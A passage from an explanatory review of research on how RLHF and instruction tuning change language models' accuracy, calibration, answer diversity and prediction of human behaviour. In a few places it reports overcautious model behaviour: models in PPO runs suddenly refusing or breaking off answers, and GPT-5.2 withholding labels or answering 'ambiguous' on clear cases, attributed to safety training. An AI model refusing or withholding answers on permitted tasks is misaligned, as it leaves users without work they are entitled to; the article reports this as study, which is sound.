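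It is also unclear why GPT-4's scores held up so well after RLHF. The model's size may have helped, or OpenAI may have mixed pretraining text into the RLHF training, as it had for InstructGPT. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and the details of its training, so outsiders can't tell how much either factor contributed.

### The longer the training, the larger the loss

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues tracked a model's test scores during RLHF as well as before and after it. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters and publicly available pretraining data. They first fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data.

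Their main method was rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. During training, they tested the model on reading with SQuAD and DROP, translation from French, and what they call common sense, which includes the ARC science questions.

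As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common sense scores rose at first and fell later. Whether RLHF appears to have improved the model in this run therefore depends on which skill is tested and when training stops.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT for twice as long as usual. Early in training, it scored higher than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2. By the end, it scored slightly lower than GPT-3 on both, even with pretraining text mixed in. The result comes from three runs with different random seeds, so it is more reliable than most of the comparisons here.

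These experiments help explain why published results differ so much, since developers stop training at different points and rarely publish intermediate scores. They also suggest that developers have some control over how much ability a model loses. Lin and colleagues found that stopping early preserved more of the model's older abilities but left it with a lower reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better compromise than almost any other method they tried.

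The training method makes a difference too. Lin and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, caused less forgetting than their other methods. They also tested Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had trained with DPO. Blending its weights with those from before DPO raised reading by 1.5 F1 points, translation by 0.7 BLEU points and common sense by 0.2 percentage points. Blending may not have recovered the full loss, but these gains suggest that DPO did much less damage to this model than PPO had done to GPT-3.

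PPO can also fail outright. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a model would sometimes suddenly start refusing to answer or breaking off mid-sentence, and its reward would collapse. The researchers ran PPO with three random seeds and kept the best model. PPO results therefore depend on how careful the tuning was, and the damage from a badly tuned run can look like an unavoidable effect of alignment.

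### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

Most assistants go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RLHF, so RLHF may not account for every difference between a base model and an assistant. For the largest GPT-3, though, most of the drop in few-shot scores does seem to come from reinforcement learning. The PPO model lost 18 points on SQuADv2, compared with 4 for the SFT model. It lost 13 on translation, compared with 5, and 7.5 on DROP, where the SFT model lost nothing.

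This comparison is flawed because the PPO model did not start from that SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the table for 16 passes over the demonstrations. They started PPO from a separate model, trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and published no test scores for it. That model probably lost less than the SFT model in the table, because its training was gentler. If so, reinforcement learning lowered scores even more than the comparison suggests.

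The results differ for the smallest GPT-3, where supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human answers was enough to cause the whole loss on SQuADv2. The few-shot score fell from 58.9 to 46.6 after SFT, and the PPO model of the same size scored slightly higher, at 48.1. HellaSwag results are mixed even for the largest model, which scored 74.1% after SFT and 75.9% after PPO.

The result also changes with the prompt. Without worked examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1, so supervised fine-tuning seems to have caused most of the decline. With four worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model matched GPT-3, so supervised fine-tuning cannot have erased the ability to answer these questions. The PPO model still trailed by 7.5 points with the same examples.

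Work outside OpenAI doesn't settle whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning causes the losses. Bai and colleagues used no supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and their small models still lost ability, so reinforcement learning can do harm without it. Their large models held up well, however, which might suggest that the supervised step causes some of the losses seen elsewhere. Lin and colleagues measured losses relative to a model that had already been fine-tuned, which excludes damage from the earlier supervised training. But their main result used rejection sampling, which is itself a kind of supervised fine-tuning, on answers that the model wrote and a reward model chose. The result shows that optimizing for a learned reward can reduce ability even without PPO.

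### Safety training and reasoning models

The question comes up again with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because developers often train them for reasoning first and safety afterwards. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that this later safety training made such models refuse harmful requests again but lowered their accuracy on reasoning tests. Accuracy fell more when the training examples were brief refusals with hardly any reasoning than when they were safe answers with a full chain of thought.

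This loss is more worrying than a lower F1 score on SQuADv2, because customers want these models to reason. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, trained their large models to avoid harm and saw no general loss. But Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their result is little evidence of how much accuracy the models would have lost with reinforcement learning. The difference between the two sets of examples suggests that the models lost accuracy partly because they learned to answer without thinking first, and a developer can avoid some of that loss by choosing better examples.

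## When a tuned model does worse, is the ability gone or only harder to bring out?

Often the ability is only harder to bring out. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave base and tuned models grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K test, with 20 attempts at each problem. Without worked examples in the prompt, the tuned version of Llama3-70B solved 58% of the problems, while its base model solved 91%. With eight examples, the tuned model solved 92%. Only the prompt had changed, so the tuned model must already have had the ability.

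Other losses are harder to interpret. After RLHF, the largest GPT-3 model still scored lower than its base model on DROP, even with four worked examples in the prompt. RLHF may have erased some of the ability, or these may have been the wrong examples to bring it out.

### How to look for a hidden ability

A model can score lower on accuracy because it has lost knowledge or because it answers in the wrong format. A model that has forgotten the capital of Australia gets no credit, and neither does one that writes "Canberra" when the marking program accepts only the letter B. Testers need a second test on the same questions to tell which failure occurred.

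The easiest way to retest the model is to add worked examples to the prompt. Another way is to change the answer format. For example, testers can let the model reply in its own words and have a second model pick out the answer.

A third approach is to read the token probabilities instead of the generated text. Suppose a tuned model is asked for the capital of Australia, greets the user and never answers. Testers can supply the words "The capital of Australia is" and compare the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the next word. If "Canberra" is much more likely, the model still has the information. This works for short answers and multiple choice, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can write a working program. It can also overstate a model's ability, because ranking a few given options is easier than producing an answer.

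Brief retraining needs the most care of these tests, because it could teach the ability again. Testers can avoid this problem by asking about facts that weren't in the retraining data. If a model seems to have forgotten the world's capitals, for example, they could retrain it on half of the countries and then ask about the other half. If it answers correctly, it had kept that knowledge.

None of these tests can prove that an ability is gone, but the evidence for a loss gets stronger as more of them fail to bring the ability back.

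### Questions lost and questions gained

An average score can also hide losses. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions right both before and after tuning, but after tuning it misses ten that it used to get right and makes up for them with ten that it used to miss. Its average is the same, but the model is worse for a user who relied on its answers to the first ten.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) went question by question through about 100 sub-benchmarks for nearly 30 pairs of models. They counted answers that changed from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. They argue that facts aren't interchangeable, so remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

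Some changes are only luck. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. With four options, a random pick is wrong three times out of four, so the 30 wrong answers in the example imply about 10 lucky ones. The model really knew only about 60 answers. In general, with accuracy a and k options, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a) / (k − 1). Multiplying the lucky share before tuning by the share of wrong answers after it gives the forgetting expected from chance:

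(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after) = (0.30 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.03.

This removes three of the ten lost questions and leaves seven. The same three come off the gains.

The correction is probably too small, because it assumes each lucky answer has only the average 30% chance of turning wrong. A model that didn't know an answer before tuning will often still not know it afterwards, and a new random guess is wrong 75% of the time. If tuning changed nothing, the 10 lucky answers would produce an average of 7.5 lost questions, and the formula would remove only 3 of them.

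But real models seem to guess more consistently than this. Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times, and when they counted only questions on which two runs agreed, they found much the same pattern of forgetting. They also tested INTELLECT-2, which reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed. After the correction, it had lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%, which is roughly how much noise remains for a strong model. A weaker model guesses more often, so it would show more noise.

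### Losses by kind of training

Harmon and colleagues found more gains than losses in most of the instruction-tuned and reasoning models. These are the corrected totals, as percentages of questions:

| Training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, four sizes | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
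| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, four sizes | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of a tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, five models | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of a tuned model, much varied data | OpenThinker, three models | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
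| Reasoning training of a tuned model, much data on mathematics or code only | OpenMath2 and OpenCodeReasoner, three models | 14.9–28.8 | 4.2–6.7 |

Instruction tuning here means everything a developer did to turn a base model into its released assistant, so the study can't isolate the effect of RLHF. After this tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 8.0% of questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and 8.9% right that it had missed before, which would raise its average score by about one point. The gains were largest in mathematics. Among the Qwen2.5 models, losses fell from 8.5% of questions at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion, which fits Anthropic's finding that larger models lose less.

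The breadth of the training data seems to matter more than the training method. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between reasoning models trained by supervised fine-tuning and those trained by reinforcement learning. Models trained heavily on mathematics or code alone lost the most, especially on general knowledge, culture and the liberal arts. But the models also differed in many other ways, and the reinforcement learning targeted reasoning, not human preferences.

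Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure of forgetting also counts answers that a model can still produce but no longer gives. They prompted base models with worked examples and tuned models with instructions only, so an answer can change from right to wrong because of the prompt. On MMLU, the base models also had to answer without reasoning first, while the tuned models reasoned step by step. This difference probably accounts for some of the gains in mathematics.

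In several models, the category with the largest losses after instruction tuning was "Culture", which consists of just two tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending films. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of these questions. Both tasks have conventions that a few examples would make clear, and only the base model saw examples. The loss is therefore weak evidence that tuning made the model forget a quarter of what it knew about culture.

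The researchers also read individual answers and found more formatting failures. OpenCodeReasoner models were supposed to answer with a letter, but they gave the number when the options were numbers, and they tended to put answers inside Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B, which lost 21.4% of questions, sometimes drifted into a mixture of languages. When the researchers used another language model instead of fixed text patterns to extract answers, the results became less extreme but the overall trends stayed the same. Marking errors therefore explain some of the worst cases, but probably not the smaller losses across the other models.

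Lin and colleagues had recovered forgotten abilities by averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. Harmon and colleagues tried this with three models but got a small improvement in only one, OpenThinker. Its training had changed the weights by 1.8% of their overall size. For OpenThinker3 the change was about 20%, and the averaged model repeated words and phrases without reaching an answer. Averaging may work only when training has changed the weights very little.

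### Do base models reason better than tuned ones?

Munjal and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions. Without worked examples, seven of the base models did better on GSM8K, by as much as 32.67 percentage points for Llama3-70B. With eight examples, the base models led in four pairs and the tuned models in the other four. These are five of the pairs, with the percentage of problems solved:

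| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

The researchers suggest that tuned models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on "intrinsic reasoning". But the scores without examples are hard to accept as a measure of reasoning. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat the tuned Kimi-K2, with a trillion, by 17 points, so something other than mathematical skill must have held the larger model back.

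The prompt may be one reason the tuned models did worse. Munjal and colleagues told them to output only a block of JSON, a structured data format, with the reasoning in one field and a short answer in another. The prompt also asked for "the required score", which suits a medical risk calculator but not a math word problem. The base models could answer in any format, and a small language model extracted the first final answer from their output. Munjal and colleagues repaired malformed JSON from the tuned models but did not report using the small model to extract those models' answers. The paper also doesn't say whether they used chat templates, the special markers placed around user messages when tuned models are trained.

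The base and tuned models also made their 20 attempts differently. For a base model, the researchers took the 20 most probable first tokens and continued from each one, which produces varied answers. A tuned model generated 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that it picks its most probable token almost every time. One correct attempt was enough to solve a problem, so variety helped a lot. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, it would solve about 88% of problems with 20 independent attempts, but only about 10% if all 20 were the same.

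This difference inflates the base models' lead, but it can't explain why the tuned Llama3-70B rose from 58% to 92% when it was given examples. The examples most likely showed it how to answer in a form the marking program accepted. The GSM8K result is therefore good evidence of a mismatched format but only weak evidence of worse reasoning. Munjal and colleagues say they make no causal claims about instruction tuning, and they leave the use of identical sampling methods to future work.

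Their results on harder mathematics show how much the marking can matter. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3-8B scored 12.4 points higher than the tuned one under one marking program, and the two scored the same under another. When the researchers checked answers by hand, they found that the second program had rejected a correct fraction because of the typesetting command used to write it, and that both programs had rejected the bare letter C where the answer key had it in brackets.

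The medical results are harder to explain away. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, base models led in six of eight pairs without examples and in seven of eight with one example. Adding the example widened the gap for Llama3-70B from 7 points to 19. One example may be too few to bring out the tuned models' ability, and varied attempts probably help the base models here as well, because many clinical scores are small whole numbers that 20 different guesses could include. The data also seem to have a problem, since two unrelated base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories. These results need repeating before they can support a claim about lost ability.

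### When the format decides the score

Base models can also fail because of format. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recent news claims. Each model received a claim, some background and a set of headlines, and had to label the claim real, fake or ambiguous, with the label in double square brackets. The overall score averages accuracy and F1 across several versions of the task.

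The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.14% and the tuned version 49.96%. With headlines up to the day of the event, the base model scored 3.6%. It mostly failed to produce a label that the program could read. Being bad at judging news can't alone explain its low scores, because always giving the same label would have scored about 33%. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored about that, apparently by giving nearly every claim the same label.

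Xu and colleagues conclude that the smaller base model had the necessary knowledge but needed tuning to use it. That is plausible, but an unreadable answer isn't evidence that the model had that knowledge. Comparing the probabilities that the base model gave to the three labels would have been a better test.

Qwen3-8B gave a very different result, with 61.10% for the base model and 63.62% for the tuned one. If these scores are right, a base model can follow the format and judge the claims almost as well as its tuned version. But the paper also lists the same twelve scores for the tuned Qwen3-4B, so one of the two rows is probably mislabelled. The base version of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which doesn't have this problem, scored 53.93%, well above the Llama base models but below the 69.46% of a later tuned version.

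An earlier tuned version of the same Qwen model scored only 1.30%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a mismatch with the prompt template. Reasoning models also scored poorly when the researchers cut off answers at 128 tokens, before the models had finished reasoning. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, gpt-oss-120b rose from 26.10% to 72.13%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 1.76% to 54.60%. Someone who saw only the 128-token scores could have wrongly concluded that reasoning training had badly damaged these models.

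Caution can also lower a tuned model's score. When the headlines contradicted a claim, GPT-5.2 correctly called it fake 83% of the time and called it real in only 3 of 1,390 cases. It labelled another 147 ambiguous and returned nothing for 83, which Xu and colleagues attribute to safety training. Most of its errors therefore came from not committing to an answer.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

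The gap between the Llama and Qwen base models points to a problem with all of these comparisons. The pretraining data for many recent base models already includes instruction-like text. Developers add questions with worked answers to the training text, and web pages now contain many conversations with chatbots. Xu and colleagues suggest that more structured examples of reasoning in Qwen3's pretraining text helped its base model work out the task without tuning.

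Instruction-like data in pretraining makes a base model a poor "before" measurement. If the model has already learned to follow instructions, later tuning will appear to add less than it does. The comparison can also miss losses, because anything that data displaced was gone before the first test. This may be one reason recent studies find smaller losses than Ouyang and colleagues found in GPT-3, whose pretraining predates today's chatbots. The problem particularly affects Harmon and colleagues' question-by-question counts, since most of the models they tested came from the Qwen family.

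A cleaner experiment would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with instruction-like text and one without, then tune both the same way. This is expensive because it requires pretraining twice.

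## What does RLHF change that accuracy scores miss?

RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average accuracy but made its confidence less reliable. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on whether the model picks the correct answer. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 51% gets the same score as one that gives it 99%.

RLHF can change these probabilities even when the model learns nothing new about the subject. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. In pretraining, a model minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 70%, because A comes next that often. If training then gives one point for each right answer, a model that keeps answering in those proportions averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, while one that always answers A averages 0.70. Training on the reward therefore pushes the probability of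 A towards 100%, and the KL penalty only limits how far it goes.

### Can you still trust the model's confidence?

OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, where every question has four options. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option, grouped options with similar probabilities, and plotted the share of each group that was correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the options it rates at 30% are correct, so the groups lie along a diagonal. The base model's groups lay close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's were much further away.

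Researchers often reduce such a plot to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, it gives its chosen answer an average probability of 60% and gets 30 right, or 60%, so there is no gap between probability and accuracy. On the other 50, it averages 96% but gets only 38 right, or 76%, which is a gap of 20 points. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 10 points. An inaccurate model can still have a low ECE. If it gives each of four options a probability of 25% on every question, it will be right about 25% of the time, so its ECE will be about zero.

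In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured ECE with ten equal groups on Anthropic's base models. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as it saw the lettered options before choosing. Worked examples improved its calibration further, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made its calibration much worse. Calibration therefore also depends on format, so comparing the calibration of base and tuned models can mislead for the same reasons as comparing their accuracy.

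The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF from the same base models. It looked very badly calibrated, but setting its temperature, which controls how evenly its probabilities are spread, to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

To see why this can work, note that a temperature T changes the probability p of each option to

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options).

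Suppose a base model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and RLHF in effect raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first option rises to 97.7% and the others fall to about 0.8% each. Applying a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. Accuracy is the same throughout because the order of the options doesn't change.

Adjusting the temperature repairs calibration only if RLHF has sharpened the model's probabilities by a similar amount on every question. If it raised one answer from 70% to 98% and another from 40% to 98%, no single temperature could restore both original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature for all three tests, which suggests that the sharpening in their model was fairly uniform. But they described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning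 might distort calibration in ways a temperature can't repair. It is unclear whether one temperature would have repaired GPT-4's calibration.

In Anthropic's model, then, RLHF had mostly changed the scale of the probabilities, and the model's uncertainty could still be recovered from them. A hospital that sends a model's least certain answers to a doctor could find the temperature that corrects the scale by testing the model on questions with known answers. Someone reading a chatbot's reply can't make this correction because they never see the probabilities.

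*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured the sharpening at each stage of training using the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. Entropy averaged 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so most of the drop came from DPO. The total drop is roughly like going from 3.2 equally likely tokens to 2.2. Entropy doesn't measure calibration, since a model can be sharper because it knows more. Liu also cites evidence that instruction tuning can improve the confidence that models state in words, so stated and computed confidence may move in opposite directions.

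### Do a tuned model's answers become more alike?

A model with sharper probabilities will also repeat itself more often. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this in LLaMA 7B models tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They trained an SFT model on reference summaries, then trained it further using PPO with a KL penalty to produce the RLHF model. They also tried best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the best. This uses the same learned reward without training the policy further.

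GPT-4 judged the summaries against the references. Best-of-16 ranked first, RLHF second and SFT third on Reddit posts, and also on news articles, which were not in the training data. RLHF ranked first in a separate comparison on following instructions, and its accuracy held up better than SFT's on instructions with several steps, which differed most from the training examples.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalises better than SFT, especially when new inputs are very different from the training data. But the result for news articles may partly reflect how GPT-4 judges summaries. On a sample of 25 articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summary above the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary above it only 8% of the time. Human labellers preferred each to the reference 30% of the time.

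To measure variety, the researchers had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT summaries, in both wording and overall meaning. A third measure, of how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference.

RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had learned to use a similar style whatever the input. Best-of-16 did not have this effect on the first two measures, even though the same reward model selected its summaries. The reward model's preferences therefore can't be the only cause, and the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

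The researchers tried KL penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1.0. Heavier penalties gave less varied summaries of each post, and generally worse ones, although one might expect a heavier penalty to preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because under an overwhelming penalty the best policy is the SFT model itself, with all its variety. PPO may have failed to find the best policy in the runs with heavier penalties.

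If one summary of a post is clearly the best, a developer wants 16 near-copies of it, and it would be odd to call that a lost ability. Less variety matters more for writing stories, for inventing attacks to test another model's safety, and for any method that samples many answers and keeps the best one. The study is weaker evidence about chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between their instruction-following models, possibly because their measures suit short texts and chatbots write long ones.

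It also matters whether the discarded answers were any good. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) found that, with worked examples and hints about content, base models could give answers as similar to tuned models' answers as those were to each other. The paper argues that tuning captures the useful part of what a base model can already do as an assistant, without extending it. That supports the view that RLHF selects among existing behaviours, but it doesn't show that a tuned model can still produce the rest. Better evidence for that comes from a prompting method called verbalized sampling, which, according to Liu, recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity without retraining. The tuned model therefore seems to retain much of the variety.

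### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks need variety for its own sake. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of it. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct, and the other three came from Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. All the tuned models strongly preferred 7, as people do, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing bias. Adjusting the temperature did not remove the problem, unlike in Anthropic's calibration experiment.

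When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models used all the numbers more evenly but avoided repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which happens only about once in 650 tries when the numbers are truly random. Three repeats is the most common result in random sequences, and it was also the base model's most common result.

The researchers then had the models play 10-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of several hiding places and the program searched the likeliest one. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

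| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model was already far from random, but every tuned version was easier to beat. Both SFT and preference training made the model more predictable. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

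This loss of randomness is probably not an intended result of human preferences. A labeller who compares single answers can't tell whether 7 was a random choice, because randomness shows only over many answers. Ordinary preference data therefore doesn't reward unpredictability. The loss matters little for random numbers, which any programming language can supply, but it could matter for an agent that bargains on someone's behalf. West and Potts point out that it could also be good for safety, since unpredictability is useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

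The labellers' preferences are easier to connect to the result with poetry. The researchers collected four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones from the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. In each comparison, people chose the more original of two poems, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the preferred poem on one and the most pleasant poem on none. Across the poems, preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but was almost unrelated to originality (−0.08).

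RLHF on preferences like these would teach a model to write pleasant poems, as intended. That would suit a greeting-card company but might not suit a poet looking for a surprising line. The study had only four topics, with five poems per model on each, and it picked out the best poem, so it gives little evidence about a typical one. In fact, the base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference. OpenAI's customers may have noticed a similar difference between pleasant and surprising writing when they called InstructGPT less creative.

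### When ten identical answers mean nothing

A common way to check a model's answer is to ask the same question several times. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia six times and Sydney four times, a user knows to look it up. If RLHF makes it say Sydney all ten times, the user no longer has that sign that the answer needs checking.

Liu tested how often this happens by sampling ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA. On 40% of the questions, a program that compared wording put all ten of a tuned model's answers in a single group. A program that compared meaning did so on 79%. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave a single group of answers on 1.0% of questions, and the tuned version did on 28.5%. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 barely helped, and 38% of questions still produced a single group.

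Methods that estimate uncertainty from disagreement between samples give all these questions a score of zero. Liu measured how useful such scores are with AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. A score that never varies always gets an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. The methods therefore fail on these questions by definition, and the main finding is how common the questions are.

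The entropy of the next-token probabilities did slightly better on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603, and reached 0.724 on GSM8K. AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can be high even when the model is badly calibrated. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 84.4% across all the problems and 93.2% on the half with the lowest entropy. The tuned model's token probabilities therefore still contained some information about its likely errors, but repeated sampling was a poor way to get it.

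The size of the effect varies a lot between models. The tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B gave answers that all fell into a single group on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a Tulu 3 model. In another model family, the share rose from 0.0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, also found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect variety in different ways.

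The Tulu result is surprising because Tulu models were very predictable in the experiments by West and Potts. A model may vary its answers to factual questions and still favour one number or one hiding place. The 0.5% figure may also miss answers that say the same thing in different words. Either way, a developer who tests one kind of variety can't assume that the others have survived.

Giving the same answer every time is desirable when the answer is right. When it is wrong, repeated sampling can no longer reveal the error through disagreement, even if the model's knowledge is unchanged. Liu's figures come from a single-author preprint and need to be replicated, but they are a good reason to test any sampling-based error check on the tuned model itself.

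### Can a tuned model predict what people will do?

Social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human subjects, which requires a model to reproduce how people differ. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, report that alignment reduces models' conceptual diversity. Li, Shi and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF models also become worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. People write and do many things that a labeller would never choose as the better answer, so a model trained on labellers' choices may predict people less well.

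Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split some money. In the persuasion game, a seller described a product to a buyer who couldn't check its quality. In the negotiation game, players negotiated the price of a single item. The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and a game in which players try to coordinate on one of two options.

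The researchers gave 120 base models and their tuned versions the rules and the history of play up to each decision. They measured the probability each model gave to each choice, such as "accept" or "reject", and correlated it with what the human player chose. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won. They left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted choices, or in which both predicted badly.

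They then did the same for games played only once and for choices between two lotteries:

| What the models predicted | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models predicted people better than the tuned models in 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, but the tuned models won most of the comparisons in other games. Within the repeated games, the tuned models also did better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 pairs to 32, but the base models led by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

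Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. In a game played once, people stay fairly close to the textbook solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The tuned models' predictions were also closer to it, with an average correlation of 0.41, against 0.28 for base models. Over several rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and build reputations. A good forecast has to include this behaviour, even though labellers may not approve of some of it.

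The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models still won by about five to one when both models in a pair received plain text, and when both received the tuned model's chat format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly, didn't eliminate the base models' advantage either. That advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

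The researchers argue that tuning didn't cause general forgetting, because the tuned models didn't do worse everywhere. They conclude that the models still have the relevant knowledge and that tuning changes which behaviour they express. The argument against general forgetting is convincing, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is still there. A model could lose the ability to predict retaliation and keep its knowledge of textbook games, just as other tuned models lost particular abilities while improving in mathematics. Ten different prompts failed to restore the ability in bargaining and negotiation, which is some evidence of a real loss. Briefly training the tuned models on human decisions from one game and testing them on another would be a stronger test.

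There are other reasons for caution. The human players in the repeated games played against language models, although most did not know it. The tuned models had usually had both SFT and preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF. About two-fifths of the 235 comparisons involved Qwen models, and related models tend to succeed and fail together, so the evidence is weaker than 235 independent comparisons would be. But base models won most of their comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so Qwen alone can't account for the result.

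A model that leans towards fair and sensible behaviour is probably better for negotiation advice. The base model looks better for forecasting how customers will react to a series of offers, at least among models with public weights. Researchers who use a commercial chatbot as a stand-in for people often can't use the base model, because the company doesn't offer it.

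## How does the KL penalty work?

Without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. The penalty makes the best policy a reweighted version of the reference policy, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The coefficient β controls how steeply that factor grows.

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

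J(π) = (average reward of π's answers) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

### The policy that training aims for

The best policy follows from a few lines of algebra. Writing both terms as sums over all possible answers y gives

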